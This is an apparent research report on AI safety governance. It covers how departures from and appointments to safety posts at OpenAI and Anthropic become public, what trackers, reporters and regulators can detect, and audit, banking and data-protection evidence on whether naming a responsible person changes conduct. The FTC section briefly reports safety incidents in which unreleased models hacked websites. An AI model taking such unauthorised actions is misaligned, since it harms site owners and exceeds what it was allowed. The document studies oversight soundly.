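OpenAI seems at first sight to announce appointments to safety posts but not departures, and for departures this holds fairly well. Five people left senior safety posts, and OpenAI is not known to have announced any of their exits before the news came out another way. Altman's exit from the board's committee is an exception. Achiam's resignation is another if OpenAI volunteered the news, though he was chief futurist by then.

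Appointments fit this pattern less well. OpenAI volunteered the first members of its Safety and Security Committee, Kolter's chairmanship and Scandinaro's hiring. But Altman named Mądry's successors only after the press had reported the move, Agarwal's role came out in answer to a question, and a leaked memo revealed the promotions of Glaese and Jain. The appointments OpenAI volunteered involved a new committee, a board member and a recruit from a rival, while the others gave existing employees more responsibility. The company seems to announce appointments it considers newsworthy, and it may regard an internal promotion as routine even if the person promoted gains a say over dangerous models.

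The pattern is much stronger for whole teams. OpenAI publicly introduced the Superalignment and Preparedness teams. An anonymous source confirmed the end of Superalignment, and Brundage revealed the end of his team. The Financial Times reported that Preparedness had ended, but OpenAI disputes this. The press also revealed the end of the old trust and safety division, although OpenAI had described the teams that replaced it.

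Companies find it easy to announce that someone has left when they can present a replacement at the same time. In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a blog post thanking the departing chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, and introducing her successor, Dali Rajic. OpenAI had also announced Altman's exit from the safety committee together with Kolter's arrival, and Anthropic had named its outgoing Responsible Scaling Officer in the post that introduced the new one. OpenAI had no new Head of Preparedness to present when Quiñonero Candela and Scandinaro moved on, so the way those changes became public need not reflect a wish to hide bad news about safety.

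## What trackers, journalists and regulators can detect

Journalists have detected far more changes in safety posts than any other outsiders, but mostly at OpenAI. Groups that rate developers on safety rely mainly on published documents, so they learn which posts a company promises but seldom whether anyone holds them. Regulators have the power to ask a developer who can approve or block a model, but there is no public record of one doing so, or of one learning about a vacancy before the press did.

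### What trackers measure

A tracker is an organisation, or sometimes one person, that regularly collects and compares information about how AI developers handle safety. The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, scores developers' frameworks, and its staff wrote the study by Stelling and colleagues. Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a website that evaluates the labs, with the post *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. ConductAtlas (2026) sells alerts about changes to companies' web pages.

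| Tracker | Where the evidence comes from | Does it ask who holds a safety post? | Would a vacancy change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Public documents, press reports and a company survey | No | Only if a reviewer decided to count it |
| SaferAI's ratings | The text of safety frameworks | No, only whether the framework provides for certain posts | No |
| AI Lab Watch | Information collected by one person | Not checked | Not if it happened after the site's last update |
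| ConductAtlas | Successive versions of web pages | No | Only if the company edited the page |

#### The AI Safety Index

None of the index's 37 indicators covers who holds a safety post. The closest, "Risk Governance", covers whether a company has clear risk ownership and independent oversight. The Future of Life Institute summarises what each company's framework provides for the reviewers who grade this indicator. Its entry for Meta records that the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model, and gives a page number but no names. Its entry for Anthropic repeats the policy's description of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) as a designated member of staff.

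The institute also sends companies a survey, which could fill such gaps. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the latest one, sent in April 2026, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. In one question, the institute asks companies to describe their technical safety teams by name, purpose and approximate headcount, but not to say who leads them.

OpenAI left out the headcounts but volunteered the names of two leaders, Johannes Heidecke for Safety Systems and Mia Glaese for Alignment. It listed Preparedness among the subteams and projects but didn't say who ran it. The leadership information was soon out of date. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the finished index on 7 July, and three days later WIRED reported that Heidecke was leaving and that Glaese had a bigger job.

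Another question comes close to asking about an individual. Companies can tick a box to say that they have an emergency plan with "a named incident commander" and a round-the-clock duty roster. Z.ai ticked the box, which tells readers that it claims to have a commander but not who that is, and an incident commander may have no say over releases.

A vacancy could still affect a company's grade, because the reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, but the effect would be small. If the reviewers had learned that Anthropic's RSO post was empty and had lowered its grade for safety frameworks by a full letter, its overall score would have fallen from 2.66 to about 2.49, which is still a C+, because the institute averages that grade with five others.

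The reviewers would also have had to hear about the vacancy in time. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so a post that fell vacant the next day and was filled in the autumn might never appear in any edition of the index. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It credits investigative journalists with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed, so even when the index reflects a vacancy, a reporter may well have found it first.

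#### SaferAI's ratings

Two of SaferAI's 65 criteria are about responsible people: whether a company has "clearly defined risk owners" for every important risk, and whether it has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources. SaferAI scores both from the companies' frameworks, not from evidence of who is doing the work. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the practice. Stelling and colleagues note, as a limitation of their own study, that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do.

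In the July 2025 scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduced, xAI got 75% for defining risk owners, the best result of five companies, while Anthropic got 25% and Google DeepMind 0%. A year later the institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI may have had one in 2025 and lost it, but it could have earned its 75% whether or not it had one.

SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% on the executive risk officer criterion and the other four companies 0%. OpenAI's Head of Preparedness post was vacant that month, but this probably did not affect its score, because the framework then in force gave the post no task. Anthropic would likewise have kept its 75% if its RSO had resigned. Even if SaferAI did check for vacancies, the criterion makes up only about 0.85% of a company's total score, so losing all 75% would have lowered Anthropic's total by roughly 0.6 of a percentage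 point.

#### AI Lab Watch and page-comparison services

AI Lab Watch depends on one person's free time. At its launch, Stein-Perlman described it as unfunded, unincorporated and "just me". According to the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, the site was last updated on 15 September 2025, so it could not have recorded OpenAI's hiring of a new Head of Preparedness in February 2026, even if its criteria cover officeholders.

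These trackers also share material. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence for them, from SaferAI, and it uses AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research. If none of the three reports a vacancy, that is weaker evidence that the post is filled than three independent checks would be.

Page-comparison services work faster, but they compare only text. ConductAtlas offers same-day email alerts for $19 a month. In July 2026 it reported that OpenAI had updated its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the only change between 18 and 21 July was in the list of suggested articles at the bottom of the web page, where a new post about long-horizon models had replaced one about a bug bounty. ConductAtlas rated the change as low severity. The page it compared was only eight sentences long, so it was probably monitoring the page that introduces the framework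 rather than the framework itself.

OpenAI didn't have to edit the page when its own safety roles changed that July. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has run a similar tracker for AI companies' safety policies, and it would also miss such changes.

Comparing versions of a framework works much better for detecting changes to the positions themselves. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave examples of the bodies that would approve its response plans, including the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The comparison shows that Google DeepMind now tells the public less about who decides, but not whether the councils still exist or whether their role has changed.

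### How reporters find out

Reporters have sources that trackers mostly lack, such as leaked memos, social media profiles, job listings and former employees. All of these helped reveal the changes at OpenAI. A case at Anthropic shows how reporters can combine them.

#### Holden Karnofsky's hiring at Anthropic

Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it, but he updated his LinkedIn profile. Fortune reported the hire on 13 February, two to six weeks after he started (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*). Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He also co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and once sat on OpenAI's board.

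Outsiders could have learned little about his work from the profile alone, because Anthropic gave his title as "member of technical staff", which could describe almost any researcher or engineer there. Two people with direct knowledge told Fortune that he was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic then confirmed this and added that he reported to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who had become RSO a few months earlier. The article therefore incidentally revealed who was helping the RSO with the policy.

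As far as outsiders know, Karnofsky did not hold a designated safety role. But the article named him and reported his supervisor, his task and a possible conflict of interest. Anthropic's own documents leave out this kind of information for the RSO. Anthropic's current ban on family ties covers outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, but not the employees who write the rules. Readers may disagree about whether a marriage to the president matters in that job, but most would not have known to consider the question without the article.

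The family connection is also probably why Fortune ran the story. If Anthropic had quietly hired someone equally important to the policy but unrelated to its president, a reporter might have seen the LinkedIn update and ignored it, because an ordinary appointment to a safety committee may not be newsworthy.

Outsiders can sometimes learn as much from a third party's website as from the company or the press. The *Holden Karnofsky* page on the website of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center lists him as an affiliate and describes him as focusing on the design of the Responsible Scaling Policy. This description is more informative than his job title, but readers must already know his name to find it, and such pages can stay online long after someone changes jobs.

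Job listings describe a role but don't identify who holds it. Anthropic's 2024 listing for a Head of Responsible Scaling showed only that the company wanted to fill the position. When a listing disappears, the company may have hired someone or given up looking.

#### More leaks, more stories

Former employees often notice patterns that no single announcement reveals. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, believed resignations had decimated the company's staff working on the safety of future, highly capable systems. He could name colleagues who had left, while an outsider would have struggled to compile the same list from the company's announcements alone.

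Detecting a vacancy in a safety role depends on former employees who are willing to talk, and some companies have more of them than others. OpenAI has had public disputes about safety since 2023, and many of its former staff have spoken to reporters. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for suppressing dissent, including by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company. A vacancy at Meta might therefore take longer to become public.

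If two companies each have four vacancies in safety posts in a year, and reporters hear about three at one and one at the other, the leakier company looks three times as unstable, though both are equally bad at keeping people in these posts. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI and, to a much smaller extent, Anthropic, though there may be good stories about safety officeholders at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. This doesn't show that the other three have had fewer vacancies.

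The short disclosure lags at OpenAI are a poor guide to other developers. A company with few leaks and little press attention could probably leave a post empty for much longer before anyone outside noticed.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Employees who talk to outsiders risk their jobs. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly given the information to an outside AI safety organisation. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said they had violated its rules for handling such material. Neither article suggests that the information was about who held safety posts.

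OpenAI had done something similar before. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on one. It wasn't clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

A company has legitimate reasons to punish leaks. A safety researcher may know how to get around a model's safeguards, and passing that to the wrong person could do real harm. But employees can't always tell which disclosures the company would punish. Someone who would never share a technical secret might also decide that mentioning a committee has no chair isn't worth the risk.

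The earlier dismissals don't seem to have stopped people from talking to the press. Just three months after them, The Information learned of Aleksander Mądry's move from Preparedness, and memos from OpenAI's leaders have kept reaching reporters since. The 2026 dismissals may harm trackers and research groups more than journalists. Reporters are used to protecting anonymous sources, whereas a safety researcher might regard talking to another safety organisation as ordinary professional contact and take fewer precautions.

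The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 give employees more protection for reporting to the authorities than for telling a nonprofit or a newspaper. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it. The safest way for an employee to report a vacancy may therefore never lead to public disclosure.

### What officials have asked

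Officials can compel answers, but they need a reason to ask. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that California's law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. Enforcement will therefore have to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". To learn that a safety post is empty, the state will often depend on the same reporters and employees as everyone else.

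#### Senators and attorneys general

A letter like the one senators sent OpenAI in July 2024 can prompt a company to describe its arrangements, but a senator acting alone can't force it to answer. If the letter asks about commitments, the company may reply with a list of policies and teams without naming anyone.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more leverage, because OpenAI needed to satisfy them before it could restructure in October 2025. One of the resulting conditions bars the chair of the Safety and Security Committee from sitting on the board of the for-profit company. The attorneys general need to know who the chair is to check this, but Zico Kolter's name had been public for a year by then. The condition doesn't cover the Safety Advisory Group or the Head of Preparedness, and an official request about either would have given the authorities new information.

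#### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The most powerful inquiry so far comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI after a series of safety incidents, including some in which unreleased models hacked websites. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Curi's source said the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

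Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but gave no details (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

Neither article mentions the FTC asking who could approve or block a model. This is weak evidence that it didn't ask, since Curi's source summed up more than 50 pages in a few phrases. Even if the FTC didn't ask, internal records of an incident would probably show who made the decisions. Investigators could also ask an executive under oath who had approved a release, who had objected, and whether a post was vacant at the time.

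The FTC may learn a lot about safety officeholders this way, but its inquiry is poorly suited to detecting vacancies. The agency is looking for practices that were unfair to consumers or misled them, so an empty post matters only in cases such as when the company had told customers that someone was doing the job. The inquiry also began after things had gone wrong, and the agency would have had little reason to subpoena a company that had left a safety post empty for a year without an incident.

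Another federal initiative has the same limitation. In October, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair co-leads, announced that AI companies must notify it immediately of incidents. As Curi describes it, the requirement does not cover staff changes.

#### Did any authority know first?

In every known case, the press learned of a vacancy or reassignment in a safety post before any public authority did. The senators apparently wrote their letter without knowing about Mądry's move, and the OECD used a published article as the basis for its database entry about the end of OpenAI's Preparedness team.

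A regulator could have known about an empty post without saying so publicly. If an employee had told California's Attorney General, the state would have had no duty to announce it and might have had good reason not to while it investigated. A company could also have told an official informally. Regulators may therefore sometimes hear first, but nothing in the public record suggests that they usually do.

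Auditors may be better placed than any of these outsiders, because they can look inside a company without waiting for a leak or an accident. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy commits the company to keeping the RSO post filled, so a careful reviewer would presumably check that. Illinois's SB 315, which the Future of Life Institute counts among the state laws in force or due to take effect, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Yearly audits would still be slow. If a post was empty from March to June and the auditor arrived in December, the auditor would discover the vacancy six months after it ended, and the public would learn of it only if someone published the finding.

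## Whether naming a responsible person changes conduct

No one has tested whether publishing a safety officer's name makes an AI developer more careful. The best evidence comes from auditing, where several countries have made accounting firms name the partner in charge of each audit. Most of the better-controlled studies find little or no change in audit quality. Evidence from banking and data protection is weaker because Britain's rules for bankers combine naming with personal penalties, and EU law lets companies keep their data protection officer's name out of public view.

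### How to measure the effect of a name

Listed companies pay an outside accounting firm to check their accounts. A partner at the firm, called the engagement partner, leads the audit and is responsible for its conclusion. In the UK, engagement partners have had to sign the audit report in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. In the US, the report usually carries only the firm's name, but since 31 January 2017 firms have had to name the partner on a separate public form.

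Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they use indirect measures, most commonly abnormal accruals. Accruals are amounts that a company records before or after the cash changes hands, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for yet. They depend on managers' judgement, so unusually large ones may mean that managers overstated profits and the auditor allowed it. They may also reflect an unusual year for the business. Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are clearer evidence of a bad audit, but they typically take two or three years to appear.

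Suppose a new rule makes partners' names public at one group of companies, and serious errors there fall from 10 per 100 audits to 7. A simple before-and-after comparison can't show how much of that drop the rule caused, because errors might have fallen anyway, for example as the economy recovered. Researchers therefore look for similar companies that the rule didn't affect. If errors at those companies fell from 9 per 100 audits to 7, two of the three errors would probably have disappeared without the rule, and naming prevented about one. Subtracting one change from the other is called difference-in-differences.

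| Group | Errors before | Errors after | Change | Estimated effect of naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with newly named partners | 10 | 7 | −3 | |
| Comparison group A | 9 | 7 | −2 | −1 (one error prevented) |
| Comparison group B | 11 | 7 | −4 | +1 (one error added) |

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the rule, but not whether those trends would have stayed similar without it. As group B shows, using a different comparison group can change the estimated effect from a benefit to a harm, even with the same data on the named partners.

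### The British signature

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found clear improvements in the first year of the British rule. Abnormal accruals fell, companies became less likely to narrowly meet an earnings target, and auditors expressed reservations about more accounts. Audit fees also rose. The results were broadly similar when they compared British companies with American ones and with companies elsewhere in Europe. The estimated fall in abnormal accruals was large, at nearly half the standard deviation in a later American sample.

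However, 2009 was a bad year to start a before-and-after study, because companies were coming out of a financial crisis and other requirements of the same Companies Act were taking effect. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* (Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois, 2024) suggests that events like these may help explain why studies of naming have produced different results.

A more recent study of the British rule, *The facade of accountability* (2025), reached the opposite result. It compared British companies with those in four European markets that had adopted signatures earlier, and found that British companies manipulated their earnings more after the rule, through both accruals and real business decisions. It concludes that the signature was mainly ceremonial and that companies used it to look accountable. The second claim goes further than the evidence, since a rise in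 manipulation doesn't show that companies used the signature for that purpose. Because the two studies disagree even on the direction of the rule's effect, neither is a safe basis for predicting what would happen in another industry.

In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch audits before and after a signature rule, and also with British audits. They detected no substantial change in quality.

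### The American form

The American rule is the more useful test for AI, because its designers tried to publish the partner's name without adding to the partner's legal risk. In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors, suggested that partners sign their reports. It thought that signing would itself make them feel more responsible. Accounting firms objected that a signature would expose partners to lawsuits and mislead investors into thinking one person had done a team's work. After six years of argument, the PCAOB settled on having firms name the partner on Form AP, which they file on its website, normally within 35 days after the audit report first appears in a securities filing.

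*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audit quality and fees rose, and auditors finished sooner, in the first year that US audit firms had to name the lead partner on Form AP. The study compared audits before and after the requirement took effect, so anything else that changed in 2017 could have produced the same result.

In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) began with a similar comparison of 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure, and also found lower abnormal accruals and higher fees. They then added comparison groups: large companies that had already named their audit partner in published material from their annual meetings, companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule took effect, and British companies, whose partners had been signing audit reports for years.

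Most of the apparent improvement disappeared in comparisons with the two American groups, where eight of nine measures of quality showed no statistically significant effect. The exception was that companies became quicker to recognise bad news in their earnings. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to either of the other groups.

A small sample can give a non-significant result even when there is a real effect, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large an effect they could have missed. Compared with the early-naming companies, the plausible change in abnormal accruals ranged from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Carcello and Li had estimated a fall of 0.041 in Britain, so an effect of that size is unlikely in the US, though a smaller one is possible. Companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of being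 sued showed some signs of improvement, but not consistently across the measures, and testing that many subgroups will usually produce a few such signs by chance.

The study covered only the first year. A partner's record takes longer than that to build up, so the effect might have grown later. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?* (2021) covered up to three years on either side of the rule. According to its abstract, quality generally improved, but according to its introduction, the improvement was not statistically significant in the paper's best test, which used British companies as the comparison group.

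Naming may also have made auditors more cautious. Auditors issue a "going concern" warning when they doubt that a company will survive the next year. According to *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022), auditors issued more of these warnings after the rule, and more of them were false alarms. Opponents of naming had predicted roughly this. But at about the same time, a new accounting standard changed how companies themselves report such doubts, so Cunningham and colleagues left going-concern warnings out of their study. Some of the extra warnings may therefore be unrelated to naming.

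### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers used comparison groups. In the American studies, simple comparisons show improvement, but most of that improvement disappears when researchers account for what was happening at other companies. The British results are harder to reconcile because both studies used comparison groups.

*Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* found better audits at American companies that had chosen to publish their audit partners' names before the rule. But companies that volunteer information may have better accounts to begin with, so the naming may not have improved the audits. Similarly, if AI developers that voluntarily name their safety officers turned out to have fewer accidents, good management might explain both.

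How the name appears could also matter. A signature at the bottom of a report might affect a partner more than a database entry that the firm files weeks later. Canada offers a good test because it introduced three methods of identifying partners at different times for different groups. From December 2008, auditors in Quebec had to put the partner's permit number in their reports. Later, Canadian companies also listed in the US came under the Form AP rule, and other listed companies' audit reports had to include the partner's name. Bédard and colleagues could therefore compare Canadian companies that shared an economy and much the same regulation.

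The study used four tests, one for each of the three methods and one for the long-term effect of the permit number, with eight measures of audit quality in each. Only three of the 32 results were significant, all toward better audits, and chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5% threshold. The study therefore found no widespread effect from any of the methods. It is probably the strongest single study of naming, because its measures included restatements and one test covered the long term.

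A theoretical paper by Deng, Kim and Ye suggests that naming partners could have opposing effects. In their model, partners with a public reputation to build may cut their fees aggressively to advance their careers. If some partners do this while others work harder, the average could hide both responses. The model shows only that this could happen.

### When the client and regulator already know

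The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016), which sets out the PCAOB's reasoning, acknowledges that a company's management and audit committee knew who the audit partner was before Form AP. The PCAOB also already used information about partners to choose which audits to inspect. Form AP therefore gave new information to investors, but not to the client that could replace the partner or the regulator that could punish them.

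The PCAOB accepted that requiring disclosure of the audit partner's name is less useful when people already know it. It exempted audits of brokers and dealers from this requirement, partly because their owners often run the business and would already know the partner. The weak results of the American studies fit this explanation, since the people whose opinions matter most to the partner already knew who the partner was.

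However, knowing a partner's name does not reveal that partner's record. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, studied American audits from before partners' names were public. After a company restated its financial statements, its accounting firm often replaced the partner both there and at the partner's other clients. But firms with poor systems for managing partners kept weak ones in place, especially those who brought in large fees. The other clients may have had no reason to complain because they did not know about the restatement. This evidence suggests that naming partners publicly is most useful where a firm's internal discipline has failed.

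Investors use audit partners' names now that they have them. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that when one of a partner's clients restates its accounts, share prices at the partner's other clients fall, with returns 0.86 percentage points lower than those of other companies affected by the restatement. The drop is bigger when the restatement is more severe. This gives partners a reason to protect their reputations, but it doesn't show that they audit more carefully. The price reaction also depends on a public event, the restatement, that investors can connect to a name.

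Withholding names can cast suspicion on people who did nothing wrong. In 2017 KPMG dismissed partners without naming them. The dismissals were over the firm's use of confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* (2023) points out that investors couldn't tell whether a company's audit partner had left because of the scandal or through routine rotation. Outsiders have the same difficulty when an AI safety officer changes jobs without explanation.

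Form AP would be a poor model for reporting vacancies. Some commenters on the proposal wanted firms to report a change of partner when it happened, but a new name appears only with the next audit report, according to the SEC notice. If a partner moves to other work just after one year's report, the database can show the old name for most of the following year. Firms also make mistakes on the form. Eight years after the rule began, the PCAOB (2025) noted that Form AP accounted for a large number of the deficiencies its inspectors found. Someone would need to check a public list of safety officeholders too.

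### British bankers: names with penalties attached

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to British banks since March 2016 and now covers most of the financial industry. It followed a parliamentary inquiry into the banking crisis, which found that senior bankers had avoided blame by pointing to collective decisions. The regime has several parts that an AI safety framework could copy separately.

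- **Statements of responsibilities.** Each senior manager has a document that sets out what they are personally responsible for. The bank gives it to the regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which must approve the manager before they start. The public doesn't see it.
- **The public register.** Anyone can look up a senior manager's name, their official function and when they began it. A bank normally has seven business days to tell the regulator that someone has stopped performing a function, even if they remain at the bank.
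- **The duty of responsibility.** If the bank breaks a rule in an area that a manager was responsible for, a regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove the failure.
- **The 12-week rule.** When a senior manager is absent temporarily or leaves unexpectedly, someone else can cover the post for up to 12 weeks without approval. After that, the bank needs an approved person in the role.

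The 12-week rule limits how long a bank can leave a post without an approved holder, which naming a responsible person doesn't do by itself. If a similar rule had applied when OpenAI lost its Head of Preparedness in 2025, and the company had kept the post, it would have needed an approved replacement in about a quarter of the time it took to hire one. But a bank's unapproved stand-in doesn't normally appear on the register as the holder of the post, so even under this regime the public may not know for a few months who is in charge.

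The official evaluations of the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime are favourable, but they are weak evidence. The FCA reviewed the banking industry in 2019 and heard that senior managers were taking their responsibilities more seriously, though many firms struggled to explain what misconduct would look like in their own business. In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to give their regulator that answer, and neither evaluation compared them with similar firms outside the regime.

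Even a well-designed evaluation of the regime would provide little evidence about the effect of publishing names. Britain's previous system for approving bankers also had a public register, so most of these people's names were already public before 2016. The main changes were clearer responsibilities and a greater risk of personal penalties, and these are more likely to be the cause if bankers did become more careful.

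Regulators have seldom used the penalties. The two best-known fines were against bank executives. In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that the bank was treating as a whistleblower's complaint. The FCA later took a second case against Staley for misleading it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior roles. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over his supervision of a supplier before a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. Abarca's case is the closest to AI safety, because it concerned a technical executive's judgement about whether a system was ready. The small number of cases could mean that the threat of penalties deters misconduct, or that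 regulators find it hard to prove what one person should have done.

In July 2025 the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA proposed changes to the regime intended to halve its burden on firms. Banks had complained that 12 weeks was too short to find a successor to a senior manager and get them approved. Under the proposals, a bank would have 12 weeks to submit an application, and the stand-in could continue until the regulator decided. Banks could also report changes in managers' responsibilities less often. The regulators planned to make the first changes in 2026, while larger ones, such as taking the rules for less senior staff out of legislation, would need Parliament's approval. The proposals kept the approval of top managers and the duty of responsibility. They would make it easier to fill a vacancy lawfully but leave the regulator with older information about who is responsible for what.

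### Data protection officers: a contact without a name

EU law has a working example of regulator-only disclosure. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, many organisations that handle personal data must appoint a data protection officer, publish the officer's contact details and send them to the national data protection authority. The regulation doesn't require the published details to include a name.

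Official guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2017, says that an organisation need not publish the name of its data protection officer. It calls publishing the name good practice but leaves the decision to the organisation and the officer. The organisation should still give the name to the data protection authority. It can give the public just an address such as "privacy@" followed by its domain, as long as messages reach the officer.

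An organisation that has to report a data breach to the data protection authority must include the name and contact details of its data protection officer or another contact. It must also give these to the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. A similar rule for AI would let a developer keep a safety officer's name private in ordinary times but require it to give the name to people affected by a serious incident. This would protect the officer's privacy in most years but expose them when people were angriest, and the public wouldn't learn beforehand if the post was vacant.

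The regulation protects the officer in ways that don't depend on publicity. An organisation may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports to the highest level of management and may not hold another job that creates a conflict of interest. Under the guidance, officers are not personally responsible if their organisation breaks the law. This is almost the reverse of the British banking regime, which makes individuals easier to punish.

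There is no good evidence on whether publishing data protection officers' names improves data protection. Twenty-five authorities examined the role in 2023 and found that some organisations had not appointed an officer when the law required it, and that some officers did not have enough resources or independence. Publishing names would help people notice when an organisation has no officer, but it wouldn't give existing officers more resources.

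### What a name does without the rest

Naming a responsible person is rarely the only measure in place. Audit partners and bankers also face penalties, need a licence or official approval, and work under regular inspection. Almost none of this applies to AI safety officers.

| Person | Public name | Personal penalties for failures in the job | Licence or approval | Regular official inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
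| British audit partner | Signature on the report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American audit partner | On Form AP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Senior manager at a British bank | On a public register | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU data protection officer | Optional | Not for the organisation's breaches | No | No |
| Safety officer at a US AI developer | At the developer's discretion | None under the state AI laws | No | No |

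The penalties in California's and New York's AI laws apply to the company. A safety officer could still face an ordinary lawsuit or have to testify, and executives of a listed company can be liable for misleading investors. But there is no AI safety officer's licence for an authority to take away, and no official routinely examines these officers' decisions.

This difference could make naming more effective in AI than in auditing. American accounting firms argued that their partners were already so accountable that naming them publicly would add nothing, and Cunningham and colleagues consider this a possible reason for their results. AI safety officers are far less accountable than that. Regulators mostly don't know who they are, so naming them publicly would inform regulators as well as the public.

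The Canadian results are a reason to doubt this argument. Canada regulated auditors less strictly than the US, which left more room for improvement, yet naming partners still had no widespread effect. But Canadian partners were still under substantial supervision, so the study can't show what happens when naming is nearly the only form of accountability.

Other differences suggest a smaller effect in AI. Investors can judge an audit partner by restatements, which are public, fairly common and easy to connect to one audit. AI developers disclose some incidents but seldom say who approved the model involved. The worst accidents that safety frameworks are meant to prevent may also never happen, even if the responsible officer does the job badly. Finally, many AI safety officers lack the real authority over a release that an audit partner has over the audit opinion.

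On this evidence, a developer that only added names to its safety framework should expect little measurable change in how carefully the named officers work. Aobdia and Petacchi's findings suggest that a modest improvement is possible, particularly at a company with weak internal discipline. The officers might also recommend more delays and safeguards, some of them unnecessary. A false alarm in auditing can scare off a struggling company's lenders, but in AI it might delay a product by a few weeks, which may be acceptable if the extra caution occasionally stops a dangerous release.

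Penalties, official approval or a limit on vacancies might change conduct more than publishing a name, but the evidence for them is mostly the opinion of the people they apply to. They would also have drawbacks that publishing a name doesn't. Good candidates might refuse a job that carried personal fines, especially if the chief executive could overrule them. The case for publishing names to reveal vacancies and conflicts of interest doesn't depend on officeholders behaving differently.

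The effect of a law requiring AI developers to name a responsible person would be hard to measure. Researchers studying audits had thousands of companies to compare, but only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks. A single law could also cover all the large American developers on the same day, leaving no similar group outside the law to compare them with.

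## Whether the named person is the one who decides

A published name identifies a decision-maker only if that person can approve or block a model. Under Anthropic's rules, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive hold this power together. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Google DeepMind doesn't identify the body that decides. After two prominent decisions in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, outsiders knew who had explained each decision but couldn't confirm who had made it.

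We can compare the procedures by asking who could stop each company from releasing a finished model that crosses one of the company's capability thresholds if some of its safety staff think the safeguards are too weak.

### Anthropic: two people who must agree

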